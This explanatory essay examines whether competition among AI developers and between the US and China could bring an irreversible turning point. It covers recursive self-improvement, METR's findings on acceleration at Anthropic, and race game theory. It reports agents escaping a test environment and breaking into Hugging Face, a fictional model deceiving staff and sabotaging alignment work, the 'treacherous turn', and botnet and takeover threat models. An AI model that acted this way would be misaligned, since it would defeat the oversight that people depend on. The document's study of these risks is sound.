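# The risk of a do-or-die point in AI development, and how a lightly regulated race could bring it about

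## The argument and the terms it uses

A decisive point, in the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), is a moment after which nobody can reverse a bad outcome. Some researchers, executives and officials expect AI development to reach such a point, perhaps within a few years, and they think the manner of getting there matters a great deal. A small group of companies is competing to build the most capable systems. The United States and China both see leadership in the technology as a source of national power, and the US federal government has largely resisted binding rules. The argument that these conditions make disaster more likely has five premises:

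1. AI may reach a point after which people cannot undo their mistakes.
2. Developers gain by getting there first.
3. They therefore move faster, and test less, than they would if they could decide together.
4. Fear of losing the race also keeps governments from writing strict rules.
5. So the point arrives with too little preparation.

Item 5 is really the conclusion. It gets its own number because it contains an extra assumption about how much preparation would be enough.

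### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI is a clear example. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

Training produces a model by having computers adjust its internal numbers using enormous amounts of data. Deployment is the use of the finished model. A rule can cover one without covering the other. Campaigners who asked in 2023 for a pause on training very large models exempted systems already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). A rule on deployment alone would miss the harm a model can do before any customer has it. For example, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety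 slowdown* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* gives the example of a system trained to pick strawberries that has instead learned to pick the nearest red object. Nobody could tell the difference in a strawberry field, but near red peppers the system would pick those too.

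Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI systems building more capable AI systems, and "full" RSI means that no human takes part. Partial RSI already exists. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that AI doing AI research would set the pace of progress within a few years, in a post covered in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability.

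A race to the bottom is competition in which each developer cuts back on safety because it fears that rivals will. Suppose two companies would each rather spend three more months testing a model. If each expects the other to skip the tests and take its customers, both skip the tests. Neither gains an advantage, and both release a riskier model than they wanted to.

### The two races

In autumn 2026 the race between companies is mainly American. The competitors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its DeepMind laboratory), Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX), and newer firms such as Thinking Machines.

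The race between the United States and China runs through some of the same companies, with governments behind them. On the Chinese side the developers include DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, both of which appear in a 2025 safety index that Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reproduce. Many politicians and defence planners in both countries believe that the winner will secure global dominance, as Harvard International Review reported in 2023. (The same article put Chinese language models one to three years behind American ones, an estimate too old to lean on now.)

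The race among American companies and the race between the United States and China call for different remedies. A federal law could in principle bind every American company, and a company that wanted to slow down could then do so without losing ground to its domestic rivals. No legislature governs both countries, so slowing the race between them would take an agreement and some way for each side to check that the other was keeping it.

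### What each premise needs

Premise 1 requires a harm from which humanity cannot recover. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but leave room to rebuild, from existential risks, which either end humanity or permanently limit what it can become. After an existential harm, nobody can learn from the error. The premise also requires the harm to arrive at a recognisable point, which it may not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), includes the possibility that people prevent catastrophic misuse for some time but suffer it later, as systems, institutions and the people in charge change. If damage builds up in that way, there is no single moment to prepare for, but the pressures in premises 2 to 4 would still apply and would make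 each later correction harder.

RSI is the usual route to a decisive point in this literature, but premise 1 does not depend on it. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe another route, in which rival militaries automate their responses, one system mistakes a malfunction for an attack, and the exchange escalates before anyone can intervene. If every AI mistake turns out to be repairable, the argument becomes a familiar one about industrial safety. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Boeing, which rushed an updated airliner to market to compete with Airbus, with inadequate testing and pilot training. Two crashes killed 346 people, but an industry can learn from even disasters like these.

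Premise 2 requires only that developers and governments believe they would gain by arriving first. In the late 1950s, American policymakers built up their nuclear missiles because they feared that the Soviet Union was ahead, although the United States had been ahead all along, according to Harvard International Review. There are good reasons to doubt the present belief about AI as well. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. According to *Against racing to AGI*, "winner takes all" is the wrong description because several independent catastrophic risks would remain after someone had built an aligned AGI, and these would limit what the winner could safely do with it. If these critics are right, premise 2 is false as a statement about actual gains, but premises 3 and 4 still stand because the competitors have not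 been persuaded. Persuading them might then reduce the need for treaties and laws.

Premise 3 compares developers acting alone with the same developers able to make a binding agreement, so it can hold even if a company spends more on safety every year. It requires that safety work take time or money away from capability work, and that rivals be close enough for a delay to lose a developer the lead. A developer two years ahead could be careful without falling behind. The first condition is less certain. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks the companies underinvest massively in alignment and that spending more would be "selfishly good" for each of them. If so, part of the shortfall is a business mistake that one company could correct without waiting for the others.

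*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives an example of this attitude from early 2023. As Microsoft rushed to release its AI-powered search engine, its executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. That advice is defensible for most software, but Premise 1 would make it reckless. The two premises matter mostly in combination, because haste is dangerous to the extent that mistakes can't be fixed later.

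Premise 4 depends on officials believing that rules slow their own side but not the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed this view in September 2026, in remarks that Axios reported: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But weak rules can have other causes. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, which looks more like ordinary lobbying than fear of China. Rules are also not weak everywhere, since the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI signed the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The conclusion depends much more on whether rules are weak than on why, because strict, enforced rules would hold back the haste in premise 3 even if every developer still wanted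 to race.

That leaves premise 5 and its assumption about enough preparation. A hurried developer may get through safely if alignment turns out to be easy, and even a patient developer with no rivals could fail if it is extremely hard. The race makes the most difference between these cases, where another year or two of work would have been enough. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, but what people close to the work have said is not reassuring. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that his company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field). His personal judgement was that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is more than 10%.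 The summer 2025 safety index is a cruder measure, but it comes from outside assessors. They graded seven developers on their preparedness for extreme risks from systems at or above human level, and none scored higher than a D.

A weaker form of the argument can still work without premise 4 or the factual half of premise 2. Without premise 1, the argument would no longer be about a do-or-die moment. If premise 3 were dropped, the danger might remain, but the race would no longer explain it.

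### How the argument developed

The oldest part of the argument is the intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes the article's central passage and dates it to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is the alignment problem. Good (1962) wanted there to be only one such machine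 in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the explosion and the race in one account. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so great that nobody can stop its holder. An AI system that has an aim its makers do not share, and that lacks such an advantage, might hide its aim until it is strong enough to prevail. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, called this the "treacherous turn". He also described a "race dynamic". According to the summary in the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, if several projects are close to success and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning.

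Bostrom bases his case for speed on the claim that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, which he called optimization power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, each gain in intelligence increases that effort, and growth can accelerate unless the difficulty rises just as fast. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, admired Bostrom's book but thought it hardly settled the matter, and cited three doubts. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence consists of many separate skills that can't all be improved in one place, so a single project would struggle to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology strongly speeds its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI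 researcher, suspected that growing complexity might stop machines at a limit that human intelligence also faces. All three objections concern premise 1, not the race dynamic.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists among AI hazards an "unsafe development race", in which two teams take risks that society would call irresponsible, even though both may know about the alignment problem. It credits this conclusion to Bostrom and to Armstrong and colleagues, who had built a formal model of such a race.

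The argument reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter described AI companies as in an "out-of-control race" and called on them to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Bengio, who had doubted the explosion eight years earlier.

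No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian six months later that many corporate leaders had privately wanted one but were stuck in a race to the bottom, and that "no company can pause alone". His account fits premise 3, but it is second-hand, and executives have an obvious reason to blame their rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed instead to political developments since the spring: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The timing alone does not show that the letter caused any of them.

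A few months after the letter, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gave the race a full chapter and divided it into a military race and a corporate one. It uses a made-up calculation to explain why a sane leader might join the military race. Suppose giving more control to military AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, while holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. A leader who sees defeat as the end of the nation may accept the 10% risk, and so may the leader on the other side. In the corporate race, careful developers are slower and lose ground to less scrupulous ones, so even companies that want to take care end up racing too. The chapter's evidence is mostly analogy, drawn from car makers, chemical plants and the Cold War. These cases show that competition can reduce safety, but not how often it does or whether AI companies behave in the same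 way.

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that automated research would advance AI capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace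 automated research* also noted.

Pachocki signed, and so did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who made his own case for slowing in September. Both companies endorsed the letter. Andrew Trask's count, which thezvi reproduces and which uses staff totals from LinkedIn, gives 546 signatures at Anthropic, or 9.8% of staff, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Among large American developers, xAI was notably absent. About 4% of staff across the three companies signed, with senior researchers heavily represented, so the letter is better evidence of the views of people near the top than of the workforce. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter understated the danger. Its mild wording probably also explains why so many people could sign. Even so, the signatories, who work for the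 companies in the race, explicitly stated the competitive pressure in premise 3 and came close to stating premise 1.

Both people who take the danger seriously and those who think it exaggerated disagree among themselves about what would best shape the outcome. Some favor competition, because they think rivals stop any one developer from gaining unchecked power and customers can leave a product they don't trust. Others favor self-restraint, in which developers bind themselves to safety commitments and one developer's good practice pushes the rest to match it. A third group wants binding regulation, because they think only law can hold every developer to the same standard at the same time.

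## What would make one moment decisive

People who warn of a point of no return do not all mean the same event, and how much competition, self-restraint or regulation could help depends on which event they would have to prevent. A company might let AI build its successors with little human involvement. It might keep using a model after seeing signs of misalignment. AI systems might get hold of computers or money that nobody can take back from them. Or one company or state might pull so far ahead that nobody else could challenge its position. These events differ in what triggers them, who makes the decision (in one case nobody does) and what people could no longer undo.

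### Handing AI research over to AI

According to Landymore, in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told The Guardian in December 2025 that he expects humanity to face a choice some time between 2027 and 2030 about whether to let AI systems handle their own training. He called this the "ultimate risk" and "maybe the biggest decision or scariest thing to do", because once no person takes part in the process, nobody really knows what the systems are doing or whether anyone still controls them.

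Researchers at an AI company choose which experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what goes into the next model. Suppose the company's models become better at each of these jobs, and it hands them over one at a time because that is faster. The trigger is the step that removes the last person who would have noticed a problem. The management of one company could take that step alone, although Kaplan speaks of humanity making the choice. The step can still be reversed that day, because the company can stop the training run. But if the new model has aims that its makers don't share, and it then trains its successor and helps to test it, the error can pass from one generation to the next without an independent check. To go back, the company would have to discard every generation since the handover while its rivals kept theirs.

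Kaplan is optimistic that AI can stay aligned with human interests, and he conceded that today's systems might be the best there will ever be, though he doesn't expect that. Landymore is more sceptical. He points out that predictions of doom can work as advertising for an AI company, and that Yann LeCun, one of the field's founding figures, doubts that the technology behind today's chatbots can lead to the systems Kaplan fears.

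Nine months after the interview, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the process had started. He gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The other is the danger from groups of AI agents acting outside human control. Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He now believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. This is the assumption in premise 5, that the necessary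 preparation is achievable.

### Keeping a suspect model in use

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings that depend on a decision of this kind. An invented American company called OpenBrain uses a model, Agent-4, to do most of its AI research. Its safety staff find circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and sabotaging alignment work. A Chinese rival is only months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model.

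In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after making superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims, people give the successor more and more control over the economy and the armed forces, and AI eventually exterminates humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who help confirm that it was deceptive. The company then shuts it down and builds new models whose reasoning people can follow. Humans stay in charge, but only the few who sit on the committee.

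After the vote, the committee would have a window, perhaps of weeks or months, in which further evidence could persuade it to reverse its decision. The window closes once a more capable successor that serves Agent-4 has arrived and people have come to rely on it, because the committee can't reverse that. The story also depends on the evidence being ambiguous. If the staff had proof, even a reckless committee would probably stop, and if they had nothing, there would be no decision to make. The nearby rival matters because each week of investigation gives it time to catch up. *AI 2027* is therefore a useful picture of how premises 1 and 3 could combine, but its facts are invented, so it isn't evidence that a real committee would face the same choice.

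### Systems that nobody can recall

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027, counting from his essay), such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to keep rising if AI grows more powerful without better safeguards. He presents this timeline as a worry and shows no calculation behind it.

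This could happen without anyone deciding that it should. Agents working on some task might find that extra computing power would help, break into machines to get it, and leave copies of themselves there. Their developer might then shut down its own servers without stopping them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as the requirements for an autonomous route to catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents had a good deal of the first three. Persistence would make a break-in impossible to undo.

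Even so, a botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would not by itself be decisive. Countries have recovered from worse, and people can disconnect and rebuild computers. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the start of a harm, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it and the failure of recovery each need a separate argument. Amodei's warning covers mainly the start and the spread. For the damage to be irreversible, the swarm would have to keep taking over new machines faster than people could clean the old ones, or use its position to gain something harder to take back, such as influence over the institutions that would organise the repair.

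### A lead that nobody can contest

People, as well as an AI system, can hold what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes among its dangers a "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence. The trigger would be a breakthrough or a widening gap that gives one developer or government far better AI than anyone else has. Its leaders could then choose to use it to disable rivals' systems, entrench themselves in office or dictate terms to other countries. The irreversible change would be the loss of any outside force able to remove them.

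Successful alignment doesn't protect against this and may make it worse, because an aligned system does what its controllers want. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo recorded in September 2025, describes a world in which a handful of superintelligent systems control the robot armies, the information people see and the shape of civilisation. It would then matter enormously whose instructions those systems follow. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, humanity avoids extinction, but a small committee still ends up with more power than any government has ever had.

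The leading companies are now fairly close together, and a lead of a few months gives nobody that kind of power. Whether such a lead could do so later depends largely on what happens when AI speeds up AI research.

### How the feedback loop works

A company can get more capable models by using more computing power or by finding better methods. Economists studying this measure the methods by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better methods produce more capable AI, which then helps to find still better methods, creating a feedback loop.

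A feedback loop doesn't always lead to runaway progress, because improvements also get harder to find. Suppose a company with a fixed staff and stock of chips needs 12 months to double its efficiency. The next doubling requires twice as much improvement, since the company starts from a higher level. If the better AI lets the company produce improvements 1.6 times as fast, that doubling takes 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25 times as long, or 15 months, and each later one takes longer still. If the company produces them 2.5 times as fast, the doubling takes 0.8 times as long, or 9.6 months, and the doublings keep getting faster.

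| Doubling of efficiency | Loop that dies out | Loop that grows |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 15 months | 9.6 months |
| Third | 18.8 months | 7.7 months |
| Fourth | 23.4 months | 6.1 months |

In the loop that dies out, progress continues but keeps slowing. In the growing loop, the intervals between doublings shrink so fast that any number of doublings would fit into five years. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion this way, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, though some physical limit would prevent that from literally happening.

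Suppose, in the same example, that a second company follows exactly six months behind the leader and can't copy it. In the growing loop, the leader is twice as efficient as the follower after three years and about thirty times as efficient after four years and nine months. In the loop that dies out, the leader's advantage is about 26% after three years and later falls to about 20%. A runaway loop could therefore turn an ordinary commercial lead into a decisive one, while a weaker loop would let the follower narrow the gap.

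Cunningham and colleagues state the dividing line as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. With staff and computing power held fixed, acceleration sustains itself if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. Two effects add up to this total. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also produce better AI, which then helps with the search:

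direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has taken ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI methods have also found it to be below 1, so AI's own contribution would have to make up the difference. Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

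The loop can also start fast and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". AI may lack the judgement to choose good experiments, so progress would still be limited by human researchers. Experiments also need chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Or AI may improve only part of the process. If two necessary steps each use half of a company's computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computing needed falls from 100 units to 55. Even infinite efficiency in that step could not bring it below 50.

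Companies do not hold their chips and staff fixed. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. This wider loop can speed up progress even when the research loop is too weak to do so alone, but it is slower because data centres take time to build.

### How strong the loop is now

In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures for AI development: the trend stalls, AI makes companies vastly more productive while humans keep control of the direction, or AI takes over its own development completely. The Decoder reports that the company believed it was on the second path and thought a stall was unlikely. Human review had already become a bottleneck because Claude, its AI model, was producing code faster than people could check it.

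Three months later the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The only higher level is full autonomy, which none of the work has reached. More than 90% of the work is at the "leads" level or the one below it, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

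Anthropic reported these figures about itself, drawing on Slack messages and other internal records. They measure who does the work, and are weak evidence of how fast the models improve as a result. A company could let AI lead a quarter of its tasks and gain little speed if those tasks were the easy ones.

They are relevant, however, to whether anyone will ever face Kaplan's decision in a recognisable form. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a human. The company may have good reasons for that ratio. But human involvement can shrink this way over months, through a series of sensible decisions about how best to use people's time, without anyone choosing to remove humans from the process.

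The speed-up is harder to measure. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card also included an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up.

Better evidence came in November from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto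 freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

That is an outside judgement, but it rests on inside data, most of which the public can't check. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. The result also varies with the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.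 The starting period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May on similar grounds, citing its sample size, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own gains.

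Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues estimated in September that the loop had not passed the dividing line. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents was around 9%, though probably rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it relies partly on engineers' own reports of their productivity.

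METR's later finding is compatible with it. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, a rise of eight points is enough to double it, so a loop well below the line can still produce a large speed-up. But it can't keep the pace rising without more chips or people. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion.

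Thezvi goes further, and thinks that progress is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027* and that a "naive extrapolation" puts full RSI less than a year away. This relies heavily on one year of data from one company. But the case for scepticism has also weakened. In spring 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. He suspected that one striking result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR has since ruled out that explanation for Anthropic's acceleration as a whole.

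There is already some disagreement about whether Anthropic has crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, went further and said that the company seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If experts with unusual access can't agree on whether a company has crossed its own threshold, a committee like the one in *AI 2027* may not get a clear signal either.

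### Why there may be no single moment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden break. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow spread of those products through society. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Hospitals, banks and armies will likewise take up AI only as fast as people and organisations can change, and more slowly where errors are dangerous. Much of the knowledge needed to make a product reliable comes only from using it, and even a very intelligent system can't speed up that process much.

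Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system gets power when people give it access, and people can limit that access with familiar tools such as monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. On this view, society will have many chances to notice and correct failures, and the sensible policy is to build resilience. If they are right, a company would struggle to turn a technical lead into control over anyone, and premise 1 fails for most practical purposes.

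Their argument is strong against a sudden transformation of the economy, but weaker against the two events that start inside a developer. A company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals to adopt AI. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this, with "narrow" abilities useful for AI research accelerating while broader ones lag behind. A cyberattack doesn't depend on adoption either, because the victim doesn't have to agree to use the attacker's software. If either event happened, slow diffusion would mean that society had little experience with the systems that caused it. Their remaining claim is that power needs access, but the Hugging Face incident fits this claim poorly because the agents had not been given the access they used.

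Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), also doubt that there will be a single moment, but they are much less reassured. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need weakens as AI fills more of these roles. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and a company that sells mostly to other automated companies has less reason to please human customers. Each replacement may be cheap, popular and harmless on its own. Those who refuse to replace people fall behind their competitors, and changes in one area reinforce changes in another, as when companies use their wealth to influence the laws that might restrain them. People could lose control of their future this way even if no AI system ever deceived anyone or escaped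 from a test environment.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar path, in which people transfer authority to AI, gradually lose agency, and end up with no realistic way to regain it. They say delegation alone is not disempowerment if people keep the right to decide, can replace the systems, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. Voters could protect those conditions by acting early, while they still have power. But each step looks minor when the decision comes up, so there may never be a good moment to object. Gradual disempowerment fits premise 1's claim of irreversibility but not its claim of a recognisable point. It also broadens premise 3, because the competitors now include every organisation that adopts AI.

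Forethought takes a third position. It accepts that an intelligence explosion may well come, but rejects the "all or nothing" belief that everything then depends on whether AI is aligned. AI able to replace human researchers could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. People would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about new weapons, the concentration of power, the rights of digital minds and who owns resources in space. Forethought imagines the last century's events running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

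A supporter of the single-moment view could reply that aligned superintelligence would help with all these problems, so alignment still comes first. Forethought agrees that it would help with some, but others would arrive before such a system existed, and certain solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. This seems right, and it means that preparation has to include more than alignment. A developer that solved alignment but made no provision for who would control the resulting system might still mishandle that problem a few months later.

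### Telling a point from a slope

A runaway loop and a gradual change can look alike for the first year or so, since both begin with AI doing more of the work and progress speeding up. If the loop is running away, the pace should then keep rising even after researchers subtract the effect of extra chips and staff, with each equal gain in efficiency taking less time than the last. If Anthropic has had a one-time speedup, its pace should settle at around twice the old rate or fall back. METR's result shows one increase, and it would take at least one or two more to tell these cases apart. Repeating the assessment in autumn 2027, with the same tests and models from several companies, would be far more informative than another index of how much code AI writes.

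It would help to know how strongly each gain in capability raises research productivity, and whether the 9% is moving towards 15%. Outsiders can't currently calculate this well. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI models for their own research, though they say developers could feasibly publish it. Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Testing for the same speed-up in messier work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, would show whether the acceleration is confined to a narrow set of skills.

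None of these measurements would detect gradual disempowerment, which could proceed at any pace of research. Detecting it requires tracking how hard it would be to go back to working without AI. A company could withdraw its most capable model from internal use for a week and record what stopped working, and a government department could do the same with the AI systems it relies on. If these withdrawals become steadily more disruptive from year to year, people are gradually losing their alternatives. With a sharp point, withdrawal would stay easy until some particular model or event made it impossible, and the earlier tests might give no warning.

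## Why competing developers move faster than they would together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination would be hard when both sides want the same thing. The answer depends largely on what each company would do if its rival slowed down.

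### Two kinds of race

In this invented example, two companies, A and B, share a market worth 100. They split it equally if they go at the same speed, but if only one races, it takes 80 and leaves the other 20. Racing also brings a chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. That chance is the same whether one company races or both do, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends only on the leader's technology. The table gives company A's average payoff.

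| Company A | Company B | A's payoff if racing carries a 10% risk | A's payoff if racing carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Slows | 72 | 40 |
| Slows | Races | 18 | 10 |
| Races | Races | 45 | 25 |

At a 10% risk, A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 45 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 50% risk, A still does better by racing if B races, but does better by slowing down if B slows down. This is a coordination game, and the companies could end up both racing or both slowing down, depending on what each expects the other to do. The change happens at a risk of 37.5%, where a company racing against a slow rival gets exactly 50, the same as it would get by slowing down too.

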